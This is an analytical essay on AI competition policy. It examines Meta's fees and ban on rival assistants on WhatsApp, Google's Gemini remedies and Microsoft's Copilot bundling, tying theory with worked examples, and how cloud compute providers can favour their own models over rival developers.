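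So the fee affects competing companies differently from sponsored data. In the Bayat model, the richer provider pays and takes users from the poorer one. On WhatsApp, few assistants with many free users could have paid for long, and Meta stood to gain. OpenAI could fall back on its own app and website, which hundreds of millions of people already know, but a startup that found most of its users through WhatsApp would have to build a new user base elsewhere.

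A prohibitive price also has opposite effects in the two cases. When sponsorship costs more than any provider will pay, the Bayat model gives the same result as a ban on zero-rating, because users can still reach every provider by paying for their own data. On WhatsApp, a company that doesn't pay disappears from the app, and its users can't pay in its place, so raising the fee brings its effect closer to that of the ban on rival assistants it replaced.

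The gain to users that defenders of zero-rating rely on is also hard to see here. Zero-rating removes a charge that somebody was paying. WhatsApp users could write to Meta AI for free both before and after October 2025, so the change in terms made no service cheaper and only added to rivals' costs. Users who preferred Luzia had to settle for Meta's assistant or find Luzia elsewhere, while those who thought Meta AI was as good lost nothing, at least at first.

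Meta might ban rivals rather than charge them because WhatsApp doesn't charge its users a connection fee. In the corrected version of Jeitschko and colleagues' model, an operator with its own content does better by selling access to a rival than by shutting it out, but that operator also collects a connection fee, which rises when users have more to choose from. Gomes also suggests that a platform that is still growing needs outside services to attract users, while one that almost everybody already uses may gain more by keeping a new market for itself.

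### Meta's objections

In its most direct defence, Meta told CADE that the assistants put unexpected demand on WhatsApp's systems, and it pointed to three outages. If that were true, excluding them could have made ordinary users better off, much as limiting free video can relieve a congested network in Somogyi's model. Gomes was not persuaded. Meta had offered no technical evidence linking the outages to the assistants. It had also let them stay for three months after announcing the ban, which would be unusual in an emergency, and nobody had reported damage to the service in Italy, where the assistants never had to leave. The Commission also rejected the technical argument, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

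Meta's argument about cost is better. Meta said it lets businesses reply to customers for free because it expects them to buy other kinds of message. A bank, for example, answers questions for free but pays to send log-in codes, whereas an assistant only sends free replies. That is a fair reason for some charge, but it doesn't explain why Meta should charge the advertising rate, when carrying a few lines of text presumably costs it a tiny fraction of five cents.

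Meta also said that assistants don't need WhatsApp because they have their own apps and websites. To support this, it gave CADE monthly user figures for the separate apps of Luzia and Zapia. The two companies replied that most of their users came through WhatsApp, and that 99 percent of Brazilians with a smartphone have it installed. Gomes thought only a full investigation could settle the point. He said CADE could reconsider its order if most users turned out to prefer the separate apps.

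He also raised a connection with literal zero-rating. Brazilian mobile operators zero-rate WhatsApp, so asking an assistant a question there doesn't use the customer's data, while asking it in the assistant's own app does. Text uses little data, so the saving is normally small, but it matters much more to customers who have used up their allowance and can still open WhatsApp but not much else. While the ban applied, Meta AI was the only assistant they could use.

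Meta responded publicly to the EU order by saying that OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies would now use a paid product for free, at the expense of the many European companies that pay. The largest assistants do save the most, since the saving grows with every message. But the European companies do not pay for replies to their customers either. They pay for marketing, notifications and log-in codes, and the order doesn't change those prices. Ribera answered in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that the order protects assistants "large and small", and that half of the complainants were American.

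### Refusing access to something already open

EU law forbids dominant companies from abusing their position, but it rarely forces them to share what they have built. Under the 1998 *Bronner* judgment, a dominant company that refuses to let a rival use its infrastructure breaks the law only under strict conditions. One is that the infrastructure must be indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute. That would be hard to show for WhatsApp, since people already use assistants without it.

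The Commission instead relied on a February 2025 ruling about Google's Android Auto, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that indispensability is not required when a company developed its infrastructure for others to use. The Court treated others' existing access as evidence of that purpose. Meta had built the WhatsApp interface for outside businesses and had kept it open to them since at least May 2022, so the Commission called the ban a refusal of access to infrastructure that was previously open to third parties. It therefore had to show, for the time being, only that Meta's conduct was not normal competition and could exclude rivals.

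The Commission applied the same analysis to the fee. Its preliminary view was that charging rivals a price they cannot sustain is equivalent to refusing them access, and that letting them in for the fee therefore did not restore access.

By Schrepel's count, this is the only one of 676 Commission decisions that cites the Android Auto judgment. In older cases where a dominant company cut off a customer, the Commission considered the earlier supply as part of the strict test, but here it used the earlier access to decide which test applied.

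Meta's own invitations therefore count heavily against it. Dominant companies usually argue that a duty to share discourages investment, and the Commission replied that Meta had already decided to invest and to open the interface. This reply defeats the argument for WhatsApp's existing interface but is weaker for future ones. A platform that knows it may be unable to close an interface, or to start charging for it, has a reason not to open it or to charge from the first day. Either choice could also hurt startups that depend on such interfaces.

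### The dispute over a price of zero

Schrepel mainly criticizes the price. He examined 108 EU decisions and judgments on access to something a dominant company controls, from 73 cases since 1974, and found no earlier Commission order under the ban on abuse of dominance that set the price at zero. The decision also leaves open what fee would be lawful. Meta knows that its March rates were too high, but not whether one cent or a tenth of a cent would be acceptable.

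Ribera argued that the Commission had invented nothing and was only asking Meta to return to what it had been doing voluntarily. Both points are correct, but they leave out that Meta had set the zero price for businesses that would also buy other messages, and had not promised to keep it for another three years.

For a temporary order, a fee of zero has a practical advantage, because any other figure would have required the Commission to work out Meta's costs while startups waited. Setting the fee too low also does less harm than setting it too high. If the right fee was a tenth of a cent and the Commission chose zero, Meta loses 30 cents a month on a user who gets 300 answers. If the Commission had let the March fee stand and it was too high, some assistants might have closed before a final ruling could help them. This reasoning becomes weaker the longer the order lasts, and it hardly applies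 to OpenAI, which was in no danger of closing.

Poke's makers told Ferrari and Crofts that they were open to "reasonable" charges and would rather pay per user than per message. A monthly fee of 20 cents per user would leave some revenue for an assistant that earns 50 cents per user, and the fee would not rise with each question. It would be less suitable for an assistant with millions of users who write to it twice a month.

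Meta challenged the order at the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. An appeal does not automatically suspend such an order. The Commission's main investigation was still running in November.

The interim measures that the Commission imposed on IMS Health in 2001 are a discouraging precedent for it. The court suspended them within months because it had serious doubts about the legal reasoning and did not think the harm irreparable. The Commission eventually withdrew them, as the law firm Steptoe recalls in *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants*. Steptoe expects the main case to depend on whether access to WhatsApp is indispensable or just attractive, a test the Commission's decision rejects. If the judges apply it, Meta's argument about other routes to users, which has counted for little so far, could win it the case.

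### Whose models were behind the assistants

Most of the companies that complained are not model developers. GDN Online names Poke's developer, the French startup Agentik and a Spanish rival as the complainants behind the EU investigation. Luzia, Zapia and Poke are personal assistants that handle tasks such as reminders, bookings and transcriptions. They appear to run mainly on other companies' models, which makes them application developers, as Perplexity largely is. Of the assistants that had to leave WhatsApp, ChatGPT is the clearest example of one whose owner trains its own models, but OpenAI is not a small company.

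The evidence from WhatsApp is therefore mostly about assistants, which are a layer above the startups that develop models. Those startups can still be harmed, because each answer from an assistant like Luzia earns money for its model supplier, and an assistant that loses users buys less inference. A young developer that consumers don't know may depend on such customers, and the ban would keep both its own assistant and its customers' assistants off WhatsApp.

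A less noticed clause in Meta's revised terms restricts how model developers can use WhatsApp conversations. A business may hire an AI company to run its customer service on WhatsApp, but neither may use the conversations to train or improve models for anyone else. The business may use them only to fine-tune a model reserved for itself. The clause does not bind Meta. CADE's order suspended the ban on assistants but not this restriction.

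## Assistants built into software people already have: Google and Microsoft

Meta could charge rival assistants by the message because they needed its interface to reach people on WhatsApp. Anyone with a phone or a PC can open ChatGPT or Claude in a browser, so Google and Microsoft don't have that control over access. Their advantage is that Gemini and Copilot are built into software people already use.

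### Tying, default placement and access fees

The Italian authority suspected tying in the case of WhatsApp. Tying might require a phone maker to take Gemini to get Google's app store, or a subscriber to pay for Copilot to get Word. With default placement, the assistant comes with the phone or opens when the user holds down a button, but the phone maker or the user can change that.

A rival company has to pay an access fee like Meta's, and may leave if it can't. Tying and default placement cost the rival nothing directly, and its product stays available. Instead, users who want the rival's assistant have to find and install it, copy their documents into it and, if they want the paid version, pay a second time.

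That effort can matter a great deal. ICLE's *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, a paper from a research centre wary of new regulation, describes how the European Commission treated it in earlier cases. In Google Android, the Commission found that preinstalling Google's search app and browser created a status quo bias, which gave users less reason to download alternatives and phone makers less reason to install them. In a case about Facebook Marketplace, users could change how the service appeared, but doing so took several complicated steps, and the Commission gave the option little weight.

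### Why tying might gain a monopolist nothing

According to an old argument associated with economists at the University of Chicago, a monopolist has no reason to tie a second product to its main one, because it can already take its full profit on the main product.

Suppose one company makes the only office suite, and each user values it at £60 a year. An assistant costs £10 a year per user to run, and several firms sell equally good ones at that price. The company can charge £60 for the suite alone. If it adds its own assistant, it can charge at most £70, because users could get an assistant elsewhere for £10. The extra £10 only covers the running cost, so its profit is £60 per user either way. If users value its assistant at £5 less than the others, they will pay only £65 for the bundle, and its profit drops to £55 per user.

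On this view, a company that ties its products together must be doing so because the combined product is better or cheaper to supply. The argument holds only if rivals stay in the market and keep selling at cost, whatever the monopolist does.

### When tying pays

In *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (1990), Whinston dropped that assumption. A rival with large fixed costs, such as training a model, needs enough customers to cover them. If tying takes those customers away, the rival closes, and the monopolist can then charge for both products.

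To see how, suppose the £60 suite and the £10 running cost stay the same, but the platform faces a single startup with a better assistant. Users value the startup's assistant at £28 and the platform's at £20. Training costs the startup £6 million a year, while the platform has already paid to train its own assistant. There are a million users, so each figure below can be read as pounds per user or as millions of pounds in total.

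| Situation | User pays | User's gain | Platform's profit | Startup's profit | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suite and assistant sold separately | 78 | 10 | 60 | 2 | 72 |
| Tied, startup still open | 62 | 18 | 52 | −6 | 64 |
| Tied, startup closed | 80 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 70 |

When the products are separate, the platform would sell its assistant for as little as £10, so the startup can charge £18 for its better one. Once every suite includes an assistant, a user gains only £8 by adding the startup's, which is less than the £10 it costs to run, so the startup gets no customers and closes. The platform loses £8 million in the year it drives the startup out, because it has to hold its price down to £62 to stop users from dropping the suite and buying the startup's assistant alone. After that it earns £10 million more every year than it did before tying. Users are better off during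 that first year than they were before tying, but worse off afterwards.

The result depends on the numbers. If users valued the startup's assistant at £40, they would pay up to £20 to add it to the bundle, and the startup would survive with a profit of £4 million, down from £14 million. It would also survive if about 335,000 people who don't want the suite bought the startup's assistant at £28. If the startup's investors were willing to cover losses for years, the platform would have to keep giving up £8 million a year. Whinston stressed that the platform has to commit to the tie, since it has a reason to drop it when keeping it is expensive. Building the assistant into the software is a stronger commitment than a temporary discount.

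*The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power in Evolving Industries* (Carlton and Waldman, 2002) gives a different motive for tying, to protect the main product. Suppose a startup would spend £14 million in total to build an assistant now and an office suite a year later. It would earn £8 million from the assistant in the first year and £9 million from both products in the second, enough to cover the cost. If tying removes the first year's income, the remaining £9 million isn't enough, so the startup builds neither product and the platform keeps its monopoly in office software. A platform with this motive may tie even if it never makes money on the assistant.

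### Gemini on Android and in Workspace

Google's position fits Carlton and Waldman's account better than Whinston's. Search is free to users, so Google can't capture the value of a better assistant by raising the price of search, and people who ask ChatGPT questions may search less. That gives Google a reason to offer them Gemini even at a loss.

A US court has limited how Google can distribute Gemini. In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly through exclusive distribution contracts. His September 2025 decision on remedies also covered AI, because he did not want Google to do the same with Gemini. It barred exclusive contracts for distributing the Gemini app, according to the US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google*.

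The detailed terms are in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), of 5 December. For devices sold in the United States:

- Google may not make a licence for its Play app store, or for any other Google app, depend on the phone maker installing or displaying Gemini.
- Google may not make payments or licences depend on a phone maker or mobile operator keeping rival AI products off its devices.
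- Payment for placing Gemini in one spot on a device may not depend on placing it, or another Google app, anywhere else.
- Any contract that pays for Gemini's placement must end within a year.

Google had proposed a looser remedy that would have let it license Maps to a phone maker only if the phone also carried Gemini. It argued that it has no market power in AI assistants and that Microsoft does something similar with Copilot. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta replied that nobody had produced evidence of Microsoft doing so. Even if it did, he wrote, the remedies were meant to let others compete, not to keep Google level with its competitors.

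But Google is still allowed to pay for Gemini to be the default. Mehta rejected a complete ban on payments, partly because it would have hurt the companies that receive them, and declined to require screens where users choose their own default. A rival can bid to be the default each year, but it has to outbid Google and then pay for the inference of everyone who uses the assistant. This is similar to sponsored data, where the advantage is for sale and the richest company is the most likely buyer. OpenAI might outbid Google somewhere, but a young developer almost certainly couldn't.

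Small developers may get more from another part of the judgment, which requires Google to supply certain search data at marginal cost to companies that qualify as competitors. Those companies may use the data in AI products.

Mehta limited the ban on tying to AI products whose principal function is answering questions on a wide variety of topics, so that it wouldn't cover features inside Gmail, Drive or Photos. He had also refused to impose a general ban on Google favouring its own products. Google is therefore free to build Gemini into Workspace, its office suite. In January 2025 it stopped charging a separate $20 a month for Gemini in Workspace, included the assistant in its business plans, and raised the price of the standard plan from $12 to $14 per user.

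Both sides have appealed. Google asked to delay the data-sharing duties but not the one-year limit on contracts for preloading Gemini, PYMNTS reported. Mehta denied the request for now, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). The Justice Department and a group of states think the remedies are too weak and want the appeals court to stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

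### Copilot and the price of Microsoft 365

Microsoft charged its customers for the assistant it added. It built Copilot into Microsoft 365 Personal and Family, the home subscriptions that include Word, Excel and Outlook, in Australia in October 2024 and worldwide in January 2025. Subscribers got Copilot at no extra charge until their next renewal, when the price rose. Existing subscribers could ask for a "Classic" plan, which left out Copilot and kept the lower price.

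| Annual plan | Classic, without Copilot | With Copilot | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Personal | A$109 | A$159 | 45% |
| Australia, Family | A$139 | A$179 | 29% |
| UK, Personal | £59.99 | £84.99 | 42% |

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft in October 2025 over how it had presented the choice. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, Microsoft sent subscribers two emails and published a blog post, none of which mentioned the Classic plan. Subscribers learned of it only after pressing "Cancel subscription" on their account page. The regulator alleges that this misled about 2.7 million people into thinking that they had to pay more or cancel. If all of them paid the increase for one year, Microsoft collected between A$108 million and A$135 million. *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft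 misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a similar investigation in July 2026. It also reports that Microsoft no longer sells the Classic plan to new customers, so for them Copilot is tied to the home subscription.

Both cases concern consumer law, but they also matter for rival assistants. If subscribers know about the Classic plan, Microsoft has to persuade them that Copilot is worth another £25 a year, and a startup can compete for that money. Subscribers who don't know about it pay the £25 anyway, and a startup has to persuade them to pay for a second assistant. Someone who values Copilot at £10 a year loses £15 when Microsoft moves them to the new plan. They are also less likely to pay a startup, because the assistant they have already paid for costs nothing more to use.

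Free data has no such visible price, although operators may recover its cost in other ways, such as the higher connection fee in Jeitschko and colleagues' model. Microsoft's charge is easier to see because comparison with the Classic plan shows how much the assistant adds to the bill. A bundle like this can leave users as a group worse off even before any rival closes. The standard argument for zero-rating, that it removes a charge, does not apply to such a bundle.

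In business software, the concern is more directly about competition. In October 2026 the CMA proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status" there, which would allow rules on bundles, compatibility and customer choice (Salvador, 2026, *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software*). The CMA's *Investigation Notice* covers Copilot features in apps such as Word, Excel and Outlook. An anonymous provider of AI services (2026) told the regulator that many Microsoft licences come with free access to Copilot Chat. It cited an estimate by the research firm Gartner that Microsoft 365 has 77 percent of the market for online office software sold to businesses. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) sets a deadline of 13 February 2027 for the final decision.

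The think tank ITIF argues in its *Comments to CMA Regarding Its Strategic Market Status Investigation* (2026) that Copilot has no substantial market power because it competes with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and others. This is a good answer to a charge of monopoly in assistants, but a tying case starts from power over the main product, and a weak assistant would gain most from being tied to strong software. ITIF's other point, that Microsoft 365 has long been losing ground to Google's Workspace, is more relevant to a tying charge, though it is hard to reconcile with a 77 percent share.

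The closest European precedent is the case over Teams, the video-meeting and chat program that Microsoft included with its office suite. Perkins Coie's *Mapping Potential Antitrust Issues in AI Distribution and Deployment* explains that rival programs remained available but had no equivalent way of reaching users. Microsoft settled the case by committing, among other things, to sell versions of its suites without Teams at a lower price. A Classic plan that was easy to find and open to new customers would do much the same for Copilot.

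### Internet Explorer and Netscape

The best-known example of a free product bundled with dominant software is Microsoft's web browser, which Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta (2026) compare with AI assistants in *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition*. Netscape released its browser in December 1994, and within four months three-quarters of internet users had adopted it. Microsoft responded with Internet Explorer, whose early versions were poor. By 1996 the third version was only slightly worse than Netscape's, and it came free with Windows, the operating system on most PCs. Netscape needed income from its software to recover its development costs, and its paid browser collapsed.

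Whinston's conditions were all present: a rival with high fixed costs, a free substitute that was nearly as good, and a dominant product to bundle it with. Microsoft also had the motive Carlton and Waldman describe, because it feared that programmers would write software that ran in the browser and so worked on any computer, making Windows less important.

But besides giving its browser away, Microsoft used contracts to restrict Netscape's distribution, so Netscape's fall doesn't show what free bundling alone would have done. In 2001 a US appeals court upheld the ruling that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, but it set aside the separate finding of unlawful tying, and the government dropped that claim. The judgment against Google now forbids comparable contracts for Gemini in the United States, and the court found no evidence of any for Copilot.

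Chan and colleagues see three main differences between the two markets. One is the cost of inference, which has no equivalent for browsers. Microsoft's price rise is one response to that cost, which also favours companies that can pay for AI out of other profits. Google can draw on its income from search, while Anthropic and OpenAI have to rely on AI revenue and outside investors. A startup in Netscape's position today would have to cover its running costs as well as its fixed ones. (Google's advantage from owning its own chips and data centres belongs with the cloud companies.)

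Some people also use several assistants at once (multi-homing), whereas most people used one browser for everything. Chan and colleagues suggest that someone might use ChatGPT for conversation, Copilot for meeting notes and Claude for coding, and they doubt that defaults can lock in such a person. But they also report that one in five AI users has more than one app, and for the other four, the assistant that comes with the phone or the office suite may well be enough. In companies, switching can become harder over time as staff build an assistant into their routines.

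The last difference is speed. New models appear often, and researchers can leave to found a competitor, as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. Chan and colleagues infer that market positions may not last. The browser market also changed, but slowly, with Google's Chrome overtaking Internet Explorer around 2012, some 16 years after Microsoft's breakthrough. That was too late for Netscape, and the winner was another large company with plenty of other income.

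### Better products and unused ones

The main defence of bundling is that an assistant is more useful inside the software where people work. Copilot in Word can revise the open document, while users of a separate assistant have to copy the text across and back. ICLE argues that such integration improves quality and saves users trouble. It also argues that regulators shouldn't assume AI will develop as earlier platforms did, since new companies keep entering and attracting investment. If the convenience is worth more than the running cost, users benefit even if a rival loses business.

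The saving is real, but part of it exists because the software's owner decides what outsiders can connect to. With the right interfaces, a startup's assistant could also work on the open document. The CMA's inquiry covers one such interface, the Graph API, which gives other software access to data held in Microsoft 365. ICLE describes proceedings that the European Commission has opened, meant to give rival AI services the same access to Android's features as Google's own. Such access would preserve the benefit of integration for users without limiting it to the owner's assistant.

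Another defence is that heavy promotion has not guaranteed use. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that it had sold 15 million seats of the paid Copilot for businesses, out of more than 450 million business subscriptions to Microsoft 365. That is about one in 30, after more than two years of selling it to customers who already used the software. The figure excludes the free Copilot Chat and the home plans, where use is harder to judge because a subscriber whose plan includes Copilot may never open it. Google's first chatbot, Bard, did not match ChatGPT's success despite Google's enormous reach.

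Gemini, Bard's successor, has done better. Chan and colleagues cite app data from early 2026 in which ChatGPT's share was falling while Google and others closed the gap. They count Google among the three leading developers, and Google has spread Gemini across its products. Bundling Internet Explorer with Windows also did little for it until it was nearly as good as Netscape. In both cases, distribution seems to have mattered most once quality was close. A startup with a clearly better assistant can probably survive a bundle, as in the £40 example, but one that is only slightly better is in much more danger.

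A bundle also does not shut out every outside developer. According to ICLE, Copilot at first relied heavily on OpenAI's models, and Microsoft has since combined them with its own and others'. OpenAI could therefore lose a ChatGPT subscriber to Copilot and still earn some money from Copilot's answers. That income lasts only as long as Microsoft keeps buying access to OpenAI's models, and Microsoft may never offer a less established developer a similar deal.

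## When the owner of the compute also sells models

Microsoft pays OpenAI for some of Copilot's answers, but OpenAI pays Microsoft for compute. The big cloud companies sell models as well as compute, so any of them can hurt a rival developer without controlling its access to users.

### How a developer gets compute

Few developers can afford to buy and run their own chips. *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (Meyers and Bourreau, 2025) gives Meta and Samsung as examples of those that can. Most developers rent, either from a general cloud company or from a specialist such as CoreWeave. Research institutions often offer free use of supercomputers in return for published results, but usually for a limited time, which suits training a model better than serving customers every day.

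Some smaller cloud companies cannot afford the equipment for training but can offer inference, so a developer should have more choice once its model is finished. However, a developer that adapted a model with a cloud company's proprietary tools may be able to get the model's answers but not a copy to run elsewhere. Some cloud companies also charge for moving data out. EU law requires them to drop switching charges by 12 January 2027.

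Meyers and Bourreau list the cloud companies that 13 developers used, relying mostly on the CMA's data. Eleven developers used at least one of the three largest, and eight used more than one cloud company.

Anthropic now buys compute from many suppliers but still depends heavily on the three big cloud providers. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, even if it doesn't use the capacity. That is about a third of the roughly $800 billion in compute commitments that Mowshowitz counted. Anthropic has also made deals with SpaceX, according to *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* (The Information). It agreed to buy up to 2 gigawatts of capacity from the chipmaker AMD (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts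 of GPU capacity from AMD*, 2026), and signed a six-year, $10 billion contract with Volta, a cloud startup that had only just launched (Stanciuc, *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*, 2026). A developer with a few million dollars to spend has much less to offer a supplier.

### How a cloud company can favour one model over another

A cloud company can sell its own model and the compute together for less than a rival that rents the compute has to charge. Suppose the chips for a million answers cost the cloud company $600 to run and rent for $1,000, and any developer has another $200 of costs. A startup that rents the chips must charge at least $1,200 to break even. The cloud company breaks even at $800 because it avoids the $400 markup on the chips, as an operator avoids the markup on data when it zero-rates its own content.

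When the cloud company takes a customer from a startup that rents its chips, it loses $400 in rental profit. If it sells its own model for $1,100, it earns only $300, so it would have done better to leave the customer with the startup. Undercutting is profitable only when the startup has a healthy margin. If the startup charges $1,500, the cloud company can charge $1,400 and earn $600 instead of $400. The startup then loses the income that would have paid for training its next model. If the startup rents its chips elsewhere, the cloud company has no rental profit to lose and gains from any sale above $800.

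When chips are scarce, a place in the queue can matter more than the price. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an investigation by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which found that a large cloud company had given its partner, a big model developer, priority over a startup for access to leading chips. A startup can therefore lose its place even when the cloud company isn't promoting a model of its own.

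Investors can also attach conditions about compute. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and for several years OpenAI could develop its models only on Microsoft's Azure cloud. In January 2025 the companies replaced this with a right of first refusal, under which OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the work first, and in October 2025 they dropped that too, according to Barnett's *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026). When Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic, Anthropic agreed to make Amazon its "primary" cloud provider and to use Amazon's chips for future models. That is less strict than exclusivity, but work that makes a model run well on Amazon's chips may be of little use on Nvidia's.

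### Credits and investment

The same companies also help startups. Cloud companies commonly give new customers credits that pay for compute, but only from the company that issued them. Credits can cover much of a young developer's largest cost before it has revenue. Oracle, which is much smaller than the big three, offers them too. Meyers and Bourreau think discounts are generally good for competition because any supplier willing to accept lower returns for a while can match them.

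They make an exception for discounts that depend on very high use. Suppose a developer needs $11 million of compute a year at list prices, and its supplier returns 20 percent of the bill if the developer spends at least $10 million. If it buys everything there, it pays $8.8 million. If it moves $2 million of work to another supplier, it misses the threshold and pays $9 million for the rest, so its bill rises even if the other supplier does the work for free. A commitment like Anthropic's has a similar effect, because Anthropic must pay for the capacity whether or not it uses it, so using it costs nothing extra.

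Investments are much larger than credits, and they go to far fewer developers. Microsoft has committed about $13 billion to OpenAI. Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic in November 2024, and a year later Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in it too. Some of this money returns to the investor as payment for compute. Anthropic's $44.9 billion commitment to Microsoft is about nine times the most Microsoft agreed to invest.

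Barnett counts 648 AI firms that large technology companies backed between July 2019 and December 2025, but this includes a firm again for each additional investor. Anthropic and Mistral each appear several times, and most of the firms make applications or tools. In Barnett's table, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and Microsoft backed only seven developers of general models between them. One of the seven, Inflection, stopped being an independent competitor in March 2024, when Microsoft hired its founders and senior staff in a deal worth an estimated $1 billion or more. A startup that no cloud company has backed must compete with the cloud companies' own models and with the rivals they finance.

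### When a supplier gains from serving rivals badly

A supplier that sells to its rivals earns money from them, so it does not always gain by treating them badly. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, works out when it does. The model concerns application developers that buy access to a general model from a company with an application of its own, as coding tools do when they run on Claude and compete with Anthropic's Claude Code. Besanson calls the difference in service "discrimination". It depends on these quantities:

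- α is the share of an application's quality that comes from the underlying model. The rest comes from the application developer's own work.
- m is the supplier's profit margin on each sale of its own application.
- s_U is the market share of the supplier's application, and s is the share of each rival.
- p is the price that a rival pays for access to the model.
- ρ is the probability that a rival enters the market.
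- η measures how strongly ρ depends on service. If η is 1, service that is 1 percent worse lowers ρ by about 1 percent.
- q is the quality of service that rivals get, from 0 to 1. It covers things like speed, reliability and features.

The supplier gives its own application better service than its rivals get when

α·m·s_U·[(1 − s_U) + s] > p·ρ·η/q.

The left side is the profit from users who switch to the supplier's application. The part with (1 − s_U) comes from improving its own service, and the part with s comes from making its rivals' service worse. The right side is the access revenue that the supplier loses when bad service keeps rivals out.

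Suppose α is 0.6, s_U is 0.3, s is 0.1, p is 0.1, ρ is 0.8, η is 1 and q is 0.5. The right side is 0.1 × 0.8 × 1 / 0.5 = 0.16. With a margin of 1, the left side is 0.6 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.144, which is less than 0.16, so the supplier does not discriminate. With a margin of 1.5, the left side is 0.216, so the supplier does discriminate. The supplier discriminates once the margin exceeds about 1.11.

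Of the 0.216, 0.189 comes from better service for the supplier's own application and only 0.027 from worse service for rivals. In the full model, q also changes when the margin does. If the cost of providing quality is set so that q is 0.5 at a margin of 1, raising the margin to 1.5 improves the supplier's own service from 0.44 to 0.67 and lowers its rivals' from 0.50 to 0.49. (At the lower margin, the formula implies that the supplier serves rivals better than itself, which Besanson considers implausible and can rule out with an extra cost.) A rival may therefore fall behind even though its service has hardly changed, and some users gain from the supplier's better service.

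The model probably overstates the incentive to discriminate. In the model, rivals pay a fixed amount for access, so the supplier loses revenue only when a rival stays out of the market. In practice suppliers charge for use, so they lose some revenue whenever a user leaves a rival's application.

Besanson also applies the model to real companies and estimates gaps in service of 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and about 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer products. The paper describes these figures as illustrative, but they do not follow from its formula. With the values given for Google, including 20 rivals, the gap cannot exceed 0.084 even if the lost access revenue is ignored. There is also no direct evidence of such gaps. In April 2026, Besanson knew of no public evidence that Anthropic gave Claude Code better service than it gave Claude Code's competitors.

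### What carries over to compute

The same trade-off applies to a cloud company that sells its own model. That model takes the place of the application, startup model developers take the place of the rivals, and q becomes the quality, quantity and delivery date of the chips the startups rent. The company has more reason to give a rival low priority if it earns a lot from its own model, and less if the rival can easily rent chips elsewhere.

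The price of access is likely to be much higher, though. Compute is most of a developer's cost of running a model, so a cloud company has a lot of revenue to lose. If p in the example were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the right side would be 0.48, and the supplier would discriminate only at a margin above 3.3.

Scarcity has the opposite effect. Besanson's model has no limit on capacity, so losing a rival always reduces revenue. When other customers are waiting for the same chips, a cloud company can lose a startup and rent them to someone else the next day. The right side of the inequality then falls close to zero, so even a small margin satisfies it. Startups are therefore in most danger when chips are hardest to get, which is also when they have the fewest alternatives.

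A model developer can also check more easily that it is getting the compute it paid for, because it knows how many chips it ordered, which kind and when they arrived. An application developer can't always tell whether a model has become slower or worse for everyone. A cloud company that owns part of a model developer shares in its profits, which gives it a reason to treat that developer well and to favour it over other startups. Besanson's model does not include such stakes.

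In an extension of the model that adds time, a supplier first treats its rivals equally so that they build on its service. Once switching has become expensive, it lowers the quality of the service they get as far as it can without making it worthwhile for them to leave. This fits compute fairly well, because a developer that has adapted its software to one company's chips and promised to spend billions with that company cannot leave quickly.

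### Whether several suppliers are protection enough

Barnett thinks the danger is small because developers usually have contracts with several cloud companies. OpenAI has used Oracle, CoreWeave and Google as well as Microsoft, so Microsoft cannot cut it off from compute or keep its models from others. Barnett also sees the partnerships as an efficient division of labour, in which cloud companies supply money and machines and developers supply research. Venture capital funds might not have paid for something as expensive and risky as OpenAI's early models, so a rule against such partnerships could have left the field to the large platforms.

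The best argument for the partnerships is that a startup renting compute on worse terms than Google's own model team gets may still be far better off than one that could not rent compute at all.

But OpenAI was tied to Microsoft from 2019 until 2025, and by then ChatGPT had made it a customer that every cloud company wanted. Its experience is weak evidence of what a developer without a famous product could negotiate. A non-exclusive contract also only gives a developer the right to leave, without making the cloud company treat the developer's models as well as its own. That right is of little use if no other supplier has chips to spare.

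Barnett also argues that Microsoft's ability to build OpenAI's models into its software is no problem for competition, since Google, Amazon and Apple can make similar bundles. Under US law, harm to one competitor is not enough to show harm to competition. Barnett may be right about competition, but startups could still lose. Competition among these four large companies could give users good, cheap assistants while leaving little room for a small developer.

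Meyers and Bourreau reach a similar conclusion, with more reservations. (Their project's supporters included Amazon, Microsoft, and the French and Belgian telecoms regulators.) They judge that the big cloud companies have so far helped competition in AI, because developers can rent computing power instead of investing heavily in chips. They found no evidence that the companies were squeezing out rival models. Microsoft's cloud catalogue listed more than 1,700 models and Google's more than 130, and offering the models customers ask for helps a company attract more of them to its cloud.

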